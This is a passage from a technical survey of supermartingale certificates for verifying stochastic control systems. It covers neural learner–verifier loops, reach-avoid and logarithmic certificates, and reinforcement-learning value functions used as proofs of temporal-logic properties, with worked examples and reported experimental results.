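The upper bound for ruin is tight because the search used an exponential template. The other bounds use polynomials to approximate exponentials, which requires high degrees and more time. On two further examples, whose true probabilities are 1/6 and 1/4, quadratic polynomials gave upper and lower bounds that match to three decimal places. All the systems in both papers have a single state variable, and none contains a neural network.

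### What "complete up to ε" means

Abate and colleagues prove that suitable regions exist for every *shift-invariant* property, meaning one whose truth doesn't change when a finite beginning is added to a run or removed from it. Streett and parity conditions are shift-invariant. Removing the beginning can make "p eventually holds" false, since it may remove the only state where p holds, but the automaton turns this property into a shift-invariant condition by permanently recording that p has held.

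Suppose such a property holds with probability p > 0. Then for every ε > 0, there is a region I in which the process stays forever with probability at least p − ε, and almost every run that stays in I satisfies the property.

The proof uses the probability q(s) of satisfying the property from state s. Along almost every run, q tends to one if the run satisfies the property and to zero if it doesn't. Let I be the set of states where q is at least 1/k. On a run that stays in I, q can't tend to zero, so the run almost surely satisfies the property. On almost every run that satisfies the property, q stays above some positive number, so for large enough k, all but a fraction ε of these runs stay in I. In a finite chain, q has a smallest positive value, so ε can be zero for large enough k.

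The gambler with 10 dollars shows why ε can't always be zero. Let I contain the fortunes below y. Almost every gambler who stays below y forever is ruined, which gives lower bounds on the probability of ruin of about 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200. For every y, the bound leaves out the gamblers who reach y and lose everything later. But removing the upper limit on I would also include the gamblers whose fortunes grow forever.

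Completeness up to ε thus concerns which regions exist and doesn't limit the error of a bound that a solver finds. It also doesn't guarantee that the almost-sure part has a certificate. Streett supermartingales don't always exist, so the full 2025 certificate is incomplete. The absorbing regions of Abate and Ichtchenko remove this incompleteness for countable state spaces. Henzinger and colleagues state that both parts of their certificate are incomplete.

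### When a finite horizon is more useful

For a fixed number of steps K, a barrier condition like the one that So and colleagues refuted does give a valid bound. Suppose h is at most H everywhere and negative outside the safe set, and its expected next value is at least αh(x) at each safe state, for some α between 0 and 1. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

1 − αᴷ × h(start)/H.

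To prove the bound, we average h over all runs, counting it as zero on runs that have already become unsafe. At each step, this average is at least α times its previous value, because replacing a newly negative h with zero can only raise it. After K steps, the average is therefore at least αᴷ × h(start). It is also at most H times the probability of having stayed safe, which gives the bound. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) derives bounds of this type from Ville's inequality, and *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) compares them with bounds from Freedman's inequality.

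With α = 0.9999 and the best possible start, the bound guarantees a safety probability of 99% over 100 steps, 37% over 10,000 steps and less than 0.005% over 100,000 steps.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the simpler condition that each step from a safe state stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The process then stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴷ. For example, a risk of one in a million per step keeps the total risk over 10,000 steps below 1%.

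Finite-horizon bounds are the better choice when a system has a limited service life and its risk per step never vanishes. The controller with Gaussian noise fails about twice per 10¹⁸ steps, so running it at a thousand steps per second for 30 years would carry a total risk of about two in a million.

For the biased walk, the infinite-horizon bound is more useful because the risk stays below 1.8% no matter how long the walk runs. Recurrence and persistence also need an infinite horizon, unless the user can replace them with a deadline, such as a check-in within the next hour.

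## Neural networks as policies and as certificates

The search methods described so far solve for the coefficients of V, so they need a manageable formula for its expected next value. With a neural policy, there usually isn't one. Since 2021, several groups have instead used a second neural network as V. They train it on sampled states and then check whether it meets the conditions of a certificate. The proof depends only on the check, so the training can be approximate.

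### The learner–verifier loop

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić et al., 2021) used this approach to prove that a policy stabilises a system, meaning that the system almost surely reaches a given target region and stays there. The next state is f(x, π(x), ω), where f is the known dynamics, π the policy and ω random noise. V must be non-negative and fall by at least some ε > 0 on average at every state outside the region, so it is a ranking supermartingale.

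One program, the *learner*, trains V, and another, the *verifier*, checks it:

1. For each state on a grid, the learner samples several possible next states. It adjusts V until its average over the samples is far enough below its value at the grid point.
2. At each grid point, the verifier computes a guaranteed upper bound on the true average. It then checks whether V falls by enough to cover the states between grid points too.
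3. If every point passes, V is a certificate and the loop ends. Otherwise the verifier returns the points that failed, called counterexamples.
4. The learner draws more samples at those points and trains V again.

The learner can rely on samples because a mistake in learning only produces a candidate that fails the check. The verifier needs more than samples, since a sample average matches the true average only up to a statistical error. If the loop runs out of time, the policy may still be stable, because a certificate may exist that the learner didn't find or the verifier couldn't confirm.

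V can take negative values during training. The state space is closed and bounded, so a continuous network has a minimum on it. Adding the right constant to V raises that minimum to zero without changing any decrease in V.

Lechner and colleagues assume that the system never leaves the target region once inside, and the loop doesn't check this. Without the assumption, the same V still proves recurrence, meaning that the system almost surely returns to the region infinitely often. This is because V is bounded, which makes it an ordinary Streett supermartingale for the pair in which B is the target region and A is everything else. The system may also keep leaving the region.

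### From grid points to every state

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if, for any two inputs a distance r apart, the outputs are at most L·r apart. Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates. The grid has *mesh* τ if every state outside the target region is within τ of a grid point.

Let L_f, L_π and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. Take any state x outside the target region and a grid point x̃ within τ of it, and apply the same noise to both.

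- The actions π(x) and π(x̃) differ by at most L_π·τ, so the states and actions together differ by at most (1 + L_π)τ.
- The next states therefore differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ.
- The values of V at the next states differ by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_π)τ. This is true for every value of the noise, so the expected next values differ by no more than this either.
- V(x) may be lower than V(x̃) by up to L_V·τ.

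The last two errors add up to τK, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (1 + L_π) + 1).

The verifier therefore checks that E[V(next) | x̃] < V(x̃) − τK at every grid point. If this holds, V falls on average at every state outside the target region. Because the grid is finite, the smallest gap between the two sides is positive and can serve as ε.

The controller x′ = 0.5x + w from the earlier sections splits into the dynamics x′ = x + u + w and the policy u = −0.5x. Let V(x) = |x| and let the target be the band from −1 to 1. Then L_f = 1, L_π = 0.5 and L_V = 1, so K = 2.5. Outside the band, V falls by 0.5|x| on average, which is at least 0.5, so any mesh below 0.5/K = 0.2 is fine enough.

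A correction of 0.5τ would have been enough here, because the fall 0.5|x| changes only half as fast as x. The general formula gives five times as much because it adds up worst cases. It does not account for the action cancelling half of any change in x, or for V changing in the same direction before and after the step.

The verifier must also bound the expected next value at each grid point, which is the average of a neural network's output over the noise. It divides the noise range into cells, finds an upper bound on V(next) for each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. The upper bounds come from *interval bound propagation*, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. For example, if two units each lie between 0 and 1, then twice the first minus the second lies between −1 and 2.

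These ranges are always valid but often too wide, because the method treats the units as if they varied independently. Smaller noise cells narrow the ranges. Lechner and colleagues compared their bounds with averages over 1,000 samples at 100 random states and found the bounds tight even with a modest number of cells.

Both test systems had two state variables. One was a linear system with limited control force, and the other was a pendulum that the policy had to balance upright despite noise in its angle and speed. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 units each, and V had one. The state space included only pendulum angles within about 29 degrees of upright, so the proof covers balancing the pendulum but not swinging it up.

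The loop certified the linear system in four rounds and 559 seconds, and the pendulum in two rounds and 176 seconds, on a four-core machine with one graphics card. Their meshes of 0.002 and 0.01 require at least 52,000 and 2,100 grid points, respectively.

As with any ranking supermartingale, the average time to reach the target region is at most V(start)/ε. If V changes by a bounded amount per step, the probability of a much longer wait falls exponentially with the length of the wait. But ε is the smallest margin on the grid, so one point that barely passes the check loosens the bound for every starting state.

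### The cost of the grid

Lechner and colleagues say the grid is the main limitation of their method, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The table gives the number of cells needed when each variable ranges from −1 to 1.

| State variables | Cells at spacing 0.01 | Time at a million cells per second | Cells at mesh 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds | 40,000 |
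| 4 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes | 26 billion |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 2 years | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The last column grows faster because distances add up over the coordinates. With a spacing of 0.01, the corner of a cell differs from its centre by 0.005 in each coordinate, so the distance between them is 0.01 for two variables and 0.03 for six. The correction τK stays the same only if the spacing shrinks as variables are added.

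A cart with a pole has four state variables, while a robot arm with six joints has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid over the arm's states would need about 4 × 10²⁷ cells at a spacing of 0.01. Noise adds more computation, because the verifier goes through all the noise cells at every grid point, and the number of noise cells grows exponentially with the number of noise variables.

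Deeper networks also make the check harder. Computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is intractable, and the simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' individual bounds. If each layer has a bound of 2, the product is 4 for two layers and 1,024 for ten. Learners therefore penalise large Lipschitz constants during training, which allows a coarser grid but restricts which functions the networks can represent.

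### Reaching a target while avoiding danger

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended the loop to properties that hold with probability at least p. The system must reach a target set without entering an unsafe set first. Their certificate, a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, is a non-negative function V that meets three conditions:

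- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε on average at every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 on the unsafe set. If V starts at 1 or below, it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, by Ville's inequality. V falls by ε per step on average until the run reaches the target or V reaches 10, so one of the two must happen, after at most 1/ε steps on average. So the run reaches the target first with probability at least 90%.

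Multiplying V by 1 − p gives a function that works as V₀ from the previous section, so one network supplies both parts of the quantitative proof. The method can't prove p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because V would have to be infinite there. The property doesn't restrict what the system does after it reaches the target.

The three test tasks were a linear system, the pendulum, and an agent steering past two obstacles, again with two state variables each. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. Žikelić and colleagues first trained each policy with 100 rounds of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then trained the policy and V together in the loop, which certified success probabilities of at least 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%.

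For comparison, they also trained V only to prove that the system reaches the target, then calculated a probability from V's values on the unsafe set. This gave 83.4% for the linear system, 47.9% for the pendulum and no certificate for the obstacle task. Training V this way does nothing to make it large on the unsafe set.

### Certifying a given policy or training a new one

A second experiment tested whether the loop could certify weaker policies, which had only 20 rounds of initial training. The loop trained either V alone or both V and the policy.

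| Task | Policy fixed | Policy and V trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | no certificate | 96.7% |
| Obstacles | no certificate | 80.9% |
| Pendulum | no certificate | no certificate |

Žikelić and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning is not enough and that a policy needs correction in the loop. The experiment supports a narrower claim because it used only briefly trained policies. It also doesn't show whether the fixed policies were unsafe or just hard to verify. For the linear system, the weaker starting policy ended with a certified probability of 96.7%, against 93.3% for the fully trained policy in the first experiment. The certified probability therefore depends on how training and verification go, as well as on how safe the policy is.

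All the successful runs in that paper changed the policy. The 2021 stability proofs left the policy fixed, but its initial training had already penalised large Lipschitz constants. Neither paper shows that the loop can certify a policy trained without verification in mind.

The difference matters to someone who has a finished controller and can't retrain it. If the loop changes the policy, the guarantee applies only to the new weights, and the new policy may do the original job worse. Lechner and colleagues note that when their loop also trains the policy, it optimises only for stability, not for reward.

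Longer tasks can be divided into stages, with each stage's target inside the next stage's set of starting states. If the stages succeed with probability at least 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability at least their product, about 0.92. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) builds policies this way. The separate grids have no fewer dimensions, but each policy has a simpler task.

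### Very high probabilities

The reach-avoid certificate becomes impractical as p approaches one. V must rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe ones, so its Lipschitz constant is at least (1/(1 − p) − 1) divided by the distance between the two sets. In the pendulum task, where that distance is 0.3, the constant is at least 30 for p = 0.9 and at least 3.3 million for p = 0.999999. V is at most 1 at a starting state, so it can't decrease by more than 1 from there, and the correction τK must be smaller than that decrease. For p = 0.999999, the grid would need more than a trillion points for the starting states alone.

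Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, let the network represent the logarithm of the certificate. It must then be at most 0 at the starting states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) at the unsafe ones, which is only 13.8 for p = 0.999999. In the pendulum task, the minimum Lipschitz constant drops from 3.3 million to 46. The condition on the fall becomes

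log E[exp(V(next)) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε.

This is the same kind of certificate as before, since exp(V) is a reach-avoid supermartingale. Henzinger and colleagues' safety function in the previous section is also the logarithm of a supermartingale. The new condition is harder to meet for a given V, because its left side is at least the ordinary average of V(next). Badings and colleagues report that the much lower threshold at the unsafe states outweighs this difficulty in practice.

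The logarithm also improves the correction between grid points. If V(next) differs by at most τK between two nearby states, then exp(V(next)) differs by a factor of at most exp(τK), so the correction is proportional to the value itself. The paper gives an example for p = 0.9999 at a state where V = 5 and exp(V) is about 148. With K = 20 and a mesh of 0.001, the expected next value of exp(V) may be as high as 145.5. The earlier check would apply one worst-case Lipschitz constant to exp(V) everywhere and subtract 200 from 148, giving a negative bound that no non-negative function can satisfy. Raising that bound to 145.5 would require a mesh more than 60 times finer, with over 3,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

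Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. One of their examples is a small network that computes

r(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·r(x₂ − x₁),

where r replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer-by-layer method gives a bound of 5 × 2 = 10. It combines the large weight 4 in the first layer with the large weight 2 in the second, although no path through the network contains both. Adding up the absolute weights along the actual paths gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so the bound is 6.

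A second improvement uses the fact that r(z) is the average of z and |z|. Without r, the network would be the linear function 2x₁ + x₂, whose constant is 2. The improved bound is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4. This bound is exact, because the function has slope 4 in x₁ wherever only its first term is active.

Their verifier also refines the grid only where needed. If a point fails the check but V does fall there, the verifier splits the surrounding cell into smaller ones, whose size depends on how badly the point failed. It returns to the learner only when a point violates the certificate's condition itself. With these changes, Badings and colleagues certified reach-avoid probabilities of up to 99.9999%. Their learner also updates the policy, so the certified policy can differ from the one supplied, despite the paper's title.

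Even with these improvements, the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A coarser mesh reduces the number of cells by a factor in every dimension, so the relative reduction is larger for a robot arm with twelve variables than for a pendulum. But at a mesh of 0.001, as in the example above, a uniform grid for the arm would need more than 4 × 10³⁹ cells if each variable ranges from −1 to 1.

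### Continuous time

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) applies the approach to systems that evolve continuously, with a given policy. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a target region and stays there while avoiding unsafe states. The condition on the expected next value becomes a condition on the average rate of change of V. With one state variable, average velocity b(x) and noise of strength σ(x), this rate is

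b(x)·V′(x) + ½σ(x)²·V″(x).

The formula contains no average over future states, so the verifier doesn't have to divide the noise into cells. But it must bound the first and second derivatives of V over whole regions of the state space. V must therefore be smooth, which rules out the piecewise linear networks that are common in discrete time.

The learner trains V on samples of b and σ, and the verifier uses interval bound propagation. The examples include a noisy pendulum with a neural controller. The pendulum's dynamics contain a sine, so methods limited to polynomials cannot handle it.

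### Which properties neural certificates have covered

The earliest neural certificates proved that randomised programs terminate. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy published a method for this in 2021 that used networks with one hidden layer and applied to a restricted class of programs. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) extended the idea to upper bounds on the probability that a program reaches a bad state. In one of its examples, the true failure probability is a step function of the program's starting state. A neural certificate can follow the steps more closely than a linear one, which has to lie well above them in places.

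Neural certificates and the work on control had therefore covered termination, bounds on reaching a set, stability, reach-avoid and reach-avoid-stay properties, but not general Streett and parity conditions. In May 2026, Abate and colleagues wrote that no data-driven method yet produced supermartingale certificates for all omega-regular properties. They proposed obtaining them from the value functions of reinforcement learning, but tested this only on a finite 20 × 20 grid world, where they could compute the functions exactly. They left neural networks and continuous states for future work.

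*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking certificates while a system runs. The earlier work on learned certificates that it cites covers termination, stability, reach-avoid and continuous time, but not general omega-regular properties. The paper cites only a few examples and doesn't survey the field, so this is weak evidence about whether learned certificates for those properties exist.

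Much of the existing loop would carry over to a Streett pair. The limit on the rise at B holds automatically because V is bounded. But the Lipschitz correction can fail on the product with an automaton. Two neighbouring states with the same noise can have successors on opposite sides of a boundary where a proposition changes its truth value. The automaton then moves to a different state in each case, and V can jump even if it is smooth within each automaton state. In the controller example, the certificate from the second section drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of the band. A verifier could use the larger of the two values wherever the next state might fall on either side, which would make the check stricter near such boundaries.

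The loop would also need to find a supporting invariant. Existing methods use the whole state space, but many properties need a smaller set, and the verifier would have to confirm that the system never leaves it. The learner would also have to train one function per Streett pair. These obstacles look solvable for systems with two or three state variables. For larger systems, the size of the grid would probably be the first limit, as it is for simpler properties.

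### What the methods assume

In discrete time, the verifier needs the formula for the dynamics, a Lipschitz constant for it and the distribution of the noise. The noise must have a bounded range or consist of independent variables, so that the verifier can divide it into cells with known probabilities. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on a model fixed at design time and may fail if the real environment behaves differently.

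The state space must be closed and bounded, and the next state must always lie inside it. Gaussian noise breaks this assumption. Counting everything outside the region as unsafe would give at best a probability below one.

The policy must have a Lipschitz constant and depend only on the current state. Standard feed-forward networks with continuous outputs meet these conditions. A policy that scores a few discrete actions and takes the highest-scoring one has no Lipschitz constant, because its action can jump when the state changes slightly. The verifier would have to treat the boundary between two actions separately, much like the boundary between two labels.

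The policy must also observe the full state. A controller that receives only a camera image could fit the framework if the image were a known function of the state with a known Lipschitz constant. Someone could write down that function for a simulated pendulum, but for a street camera the state would have to include the lighting, the weather and everything else in view.

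## Value functions from reinforcement learning as certificates

The learner–verifier loop trains a network from scratch to serve as the certificate, but many reinforcement learning algorithms already learn a *value function* alongside the policy. The value v(s) is the expected sum of the rewards that the policy will collect from state s onwards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If the rewards are in states that a run should keep visiting, v tends to rise as the run approaches them, so a constant minus v tends to fall, as a certificate must.

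Control researchers have also looked to value functions for Lyapunov functions, which prove stability by decreasing as the system approaches an equilibrium. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) examines whether a learned policy's value function can certify the policy's stability or help to build a certificate. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) points out that with ordinary rewards, the value function often can't do this. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that the negative of the optimal value function is a Lyapunov function in a region of the state space. The result holds only if the value function is exactly optimal, and such a function is hard to obtain.

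In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues prove a counterpart for Streett pairs. The policy must satisfy the property almost surely and the reward must suit the pair, but the policy doesn't have to be optimal.

### Turning a formula into rewards

The usual way to train a policy on a temporal-logic task is to run reinforcement learning on the product of the environment and an automaton for the formula, with rewards based on the automaton's acceptance condition. The algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities, because it only has to update the automaton's state after each observed step.

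A simple reward can favour the wrong policy. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that makes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability one half, makes an accepting transition at every step and otherwise never makes one. If each accepting transition pays 1, the first policy earns an average of 0.1 per step and the second earns 0.5, although only the first is reliable.

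An earlier scheme rewarded one Rabin pair at a time, and Hahn and colleagues show that it can fail too. In their example, an agent must settle in either of two good cells and avoid a bad one. Its first move takes it to one of the good cells at random, so it can succeed every time by staying there. But each pair rewards only one of the two cells, so an agent in the other cell leaves to look for the reward and may enter the bad cell. If the random moves are equally likely, the policy with the highest long-run reward succeeds with probability only 2/3.

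Their solution uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and lets the policy make the automaton's choices. After each accepting transition, the episode ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if it ends. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions almost surely receives this reward. If some policy satisfies the formula almost surely, then for every ζ between 0 and 1, any policy that maximises the probability of reward also satisfies the formula almost surely. If no policy can satisfy the formula with probability one, ζ must be above some threshold to guarantee that maximising the probability of reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

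*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors instead. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts future rewards by γ_B, while every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ. As both factors approach one, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the value of each state approaches the probability of satisfying the formula from that state. For γ above some threshold, the policy with the highest value also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The threshold depends on the smallest gap between the satisfaction probabilities of different policies, which is unknown when the environment is unknown.

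### The optimal policy and the trained policy

These theorems describe the policy that maximises the reward. Training stops after finitely many episodes, and the theorems do not show that the resulting policy maximises the reward.

In one of Hahn and colleagues' experiments, the agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions along its length but ends in a component with none, so it violates the property. The other has no accepting transitions until its end, where they recur forever. By the theorem, the second chain is strictly better for every ζ. But if ζ is 0.5 and the first chain has twenty accepting transitions, a run down it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the reward. When ζ was low, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, rated the two choices as equal after 20,000 episodes. The resulting policy chose between them at random,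 so it satisfied the property with probability 0.5.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for finite environments. Their algorithm works in stages and, with probability one, produces only optimal policies from some stage on. That stage depends on the smallest transition probability and on the gap between the best policies and the rest. Both are unknown, so a user can't tell whether training has reached it. Yang and colleagues prove that for most LTL formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment. For continuous states and actions, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists guarantees for learning LTL tasks as an open problem.

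Trained policies also fall well short in practice. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tested a task in which a robot must keep returning to a blue and a green zone and never enter a yellow or magenta one. Policies trained with three learning methods broke the safety rule in 46%, 34% and 4% of runs. Each policy had to handle many different formulas, so one trained for a single formula might do better. With a robot arm, the best method's violation rate on the same task rounded to zero over 500 runs, but each run was finite.

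### A certificate for recurrence

The simplest case of the theorem by Abate and colleagues concerns a set T that a run should visit infinitely often. In the Streett pair, A contains all states and B is T. The reward is 1 in every state of T and 0 elsewhere. The theorem has two hypotheses:

- There is a supporting invariant I.
- From every state in I outside T, the expected number of steps to reach T is at most some fixed H.

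Then V(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − v(s) is a Streett supermartingale with slack ε = (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹. The proof takes four steps.

1. At best, a run collects 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). So V is never negative, and it can't rise by more than 1/(1 − γ) at T.
2. A state s outside T pays nothing, so v(s) = γE[v(next) | s]. On average, v therefore rises by (1 − γ)E[v(next) | s].
3. Let τ be the number of steps from s to T. From the next state, the run needs τ − 1 steps to collect its first reward, so E[v(next) | s] is at least E[γ^(τ−1)].
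4. The function γˣ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of γ^(τ−1) is at least γ raised to the average of τ − 1, which is at least γᴴ⁻¹. V therefore falls by at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ on average.

For the toy agent with T = {C} and γ = 0.9, the values are about 1.53 at W and 2.37 at C, so V is 8.47 at W and 7.63 at C. At W, V falls by 0.17 on average, more than the guaranteed 0.066. Dividing V by this fall gives 50 at W and 45 at C. Subtracting 45 from both gives 5 and 0, the certificate from the second section.

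How V changes on average depends on the reward. If the agent earned 1 for working and 0 for checking in, v would be higher at W than at C, and V would rise on average at W.

### Rewards for other Streett pairs

A general Streett pair also accepts runs that eventually stop visiting A, even if they never reach B again. Suppose the toy agent can finish its task and stop. If only check-ins give reward, the "done" state has value zero, so V is highest there and may rise on average while the agent works.

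Abate and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. The *absorbing-set reward* gives a reward of 1 in B and in every state from which the run almost surely never visits A or B again. If a run from any state in I almost surely reaches a state with reward 1, and the expected time to do so is at most H from every state in A outside B, then V = 1/(1 − γ) − v is a certificate. The proof is much the same as for recurrence. Once a run has left both sets for good, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, so V stays at zero.

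The slack can be much larger in this case than the general formula guarantees. The controller x′ = 0.5x + w reaches its band within seven steps and never leaves, so its discounted reward from arrival onward is 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, the slack is γ⁶, or about 0.94, while the formula guarantees only 0.0094.

Abate and colleagues acknowledge that computing the absorbing set is usually unrealistic. On an infinite state space, the set may also be empty. For example, take a walk on the nonnegative integers that steps up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, except that it always steps from 0 to 1. Let A be {0} and B be empty. Starting from 0, the walk visits 0 only three times on average, so it satisfies the pair almost surely. But it can return to 0 from every state, so no state has a reward and v is zero everywhere. Abate and colleagues describe almost-sure arrival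 in a state with a reward as equivalent to almost-sure satisfaction of the pair. This is true for finite chains but can fail for infinite ones, as this walk shows.

The *penalty reward* avoids absorbing sets. It pays r_B in B, charges r_A in states of A outside B, and is zero elsewhere. The discount γ applies only in A and B, and other steps are undiscounted. The main hypothesis is that from every state in I, the expected number of visits to A before B is at most H. The rewards must also satisfy

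r_B / r_A ≥ (1/γᴴ⁺¹ − 1) / (1 − γ).

Then V = r_B/(1 − γ) − v is a certificate with slack r_A·γᴴ. In a state of A outside B, v(s) = −r_A + γE[v(next) | s], so v rises on average by r_A + (1 − γ)E[v(next) | s]. The next value may be negative because of future penalties, but the bound H limits those penalties, and the condition on the rewards makes each visit to B worth enough that v never drops below −r_A(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). So v rises on average by at least r_A·γᴴ.

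Outside both sets, v stays the same on average. If those steps were discounted, negative values would be closer to zero in states further from the penalties. V would then rise as a run approached A, which would violate the certificate's conditions.

For the walk that returns to 0, a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99 give v(0) = −2.94 and v(1) = −1.96, so V falls by 0.98 at each visit to 0.

When B isn't empty, the choice of r_B in this design depends on H, which is a property of the policy, although Abate and colleagues say that the design requires only the specification. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, r_B must be at least 176 times r_A. The usual convergence argument for value estimates also no longer applies directly because of the undiscounted steps, and the effect on learning is an open question.

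Using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids both designs. It turns every omega-regular property into the recurrence of a known set of accepting states, so the recurrence theorem is enough. The policy must then make the automaton's choices so that it visits those states infinitely often with probability one.

### Eight properties on a slippery grid

Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with walls. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6, while staying put always works. The letters a to e mark zones of interest, and h marks holes. For each of eight properties, they took one policy that satisfies it almost surely and one that doesn't.

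They knew all transition probabilities, so they found the exact value functions by solving a system of linear equations. The invariant was the set of reachable states in the product with the automaton. They then checked the certificate's inequalities at every state of the invariant and computed each policy's true satisfaction probability with PRISM, a model checker for finite probabilistic systems.

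| Property | Streett pairs | Failing policy's probability |
|---|---|---|
| F b | 1 | 0.1760 |
| F b ∧ G ¬h | 1 | 0.4532 |
| F G e ∧ G ¬h | 2 | 0.1051 |
| G F b | 1 | 0.2169 |
| G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬h | 1 | 0.8333 |
| G F (a ∨ b) → F G ¬e | 2 | 0.0207 |
| F (c ∧ F (d ∧ G F a ∧ G F b)) ∧ G ¬h | 1 | 0.0771 |
| G F a → G F (b ∨ c) | 1 | 0.0739 |

All eight satisfying policies had valid certificates and a PRISM probability of 1. The check failed for the other eight, and it doesn't distinguish a policy that succeeds five times in six from one that succeeds one time in fifty.

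These results follow from the theorems. A satisfying policy on a finite grid meets the hypotheses, and a failing policy can't have a certificate because the proof rule is sound. The experiment is therefore a good test of the implementation, but it doesn't show whether the method works with learned values. The largest product has at most 2,800 states, and for a chain of that size the graph test from the first section would check the property without a certificate.

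### How accurate a learned value function must be

Suppose a learned function differs from the exact V by at most η at every state. It may overestimate the expected next value by η and underestimate the current value by η, so the error can reduce the expected decrease by up to 2η. The learned function is certain to pass the decrease check only if η is below ε/2.

For a recurrence property with an expected hitting time of at most H = 100, the numbers are as follows.

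| Discount factor | Guaranteed slack | Largest possible value | Error must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000003 | 10 | 0.0000015 |
| 0.99 | 0.0037 | 100 | 0.0018 |
| 0.999 | 0.0009 | 1,000 | 0.00045 |

With γ = 0.99, the values can reach 100, but the error must stay below about 0.0018, or about 0.002% of that range. This discount factor gives the largest guaranteed slack for H = 100, because (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ is largest at γ = 1 − 1/H.

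This is a worst case. The true slack may be larger than the guaranteed slack, and only differences in error between a state and its likely successors matter, so an error that is the same at every state cancels out. But the inequality must hold throughout the invariant, and *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* notes that reinforcement learning trains on trajectories that visit only a small part of the state space. Errors are likely to be largest in states the policy rarely visits.

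The value function from training might also serve as a certificate. Under Bozkurt and colleagues' reward, v(s) = γE[v(next) | s] outside the accepting states, so 1 − v falls there in expectation by step 2 of the proof above. But their experiments used γ = 0.99999, so the fall is at most 0.00001 per step. An estimate of v would need to be accurate to within 0.000005 to be sure of meeting the decrease condition.

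For recurrence, it may be easier to learn the expected number of steps to T. This is also a value function, for a task that counts 1 per step and ends at T. With H = 100, its values also reach at most 100, but the learned values can be off by up to 0.5 because the true value falls by exactly 1 in expectation at every state outside T. However, the task has no discounting, so the expected number of steps is infinite if the policy sometimes fails to reach T.

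States outside both A and B cause a different problem, because under the penalty reward the exact V stays the same on average there. This leaves no slack, so even a tiny error can make the learned function rise. The same is true in the absorbing set under the other design, but a user who knows that set can define V as zero there. Recurrence properties avoid the problem because every state belongs to A or B.

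The user doesn't need to prove these error bounds in advance, or know H, the training error or whether the policy is optimal, because only the final check matters, as in the learner–verifier loop. A learned value function could be a good starting point for that loop, which could keep training it wherever the check fails. On continuous spaces, the slack must also cover the correction between grid points.

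The check still requires the transition kernel and a supporting invariant, and the value function supplies neither. A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the policy may violate the property, it may satisfy the property without meeting the theorem's hypotheses, or the value estimate may be too inaccurate. Abate and colleagues leave open how to diagnose and correct estimation errors.

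## When the transition probabilities are unknown

Checking a certificate requires the transition kernel. Outside a simulator, the kernel usually comes from data, and a model built from data may give a transition the wrong probability or omit a transition that the real system can make. A certificate often remains valid when the probabilities are slightly wrong, but if a transition is missing, a property that holds with probability one in the model can hold with probability zero in the real system.

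### Slightly wrong probabilities

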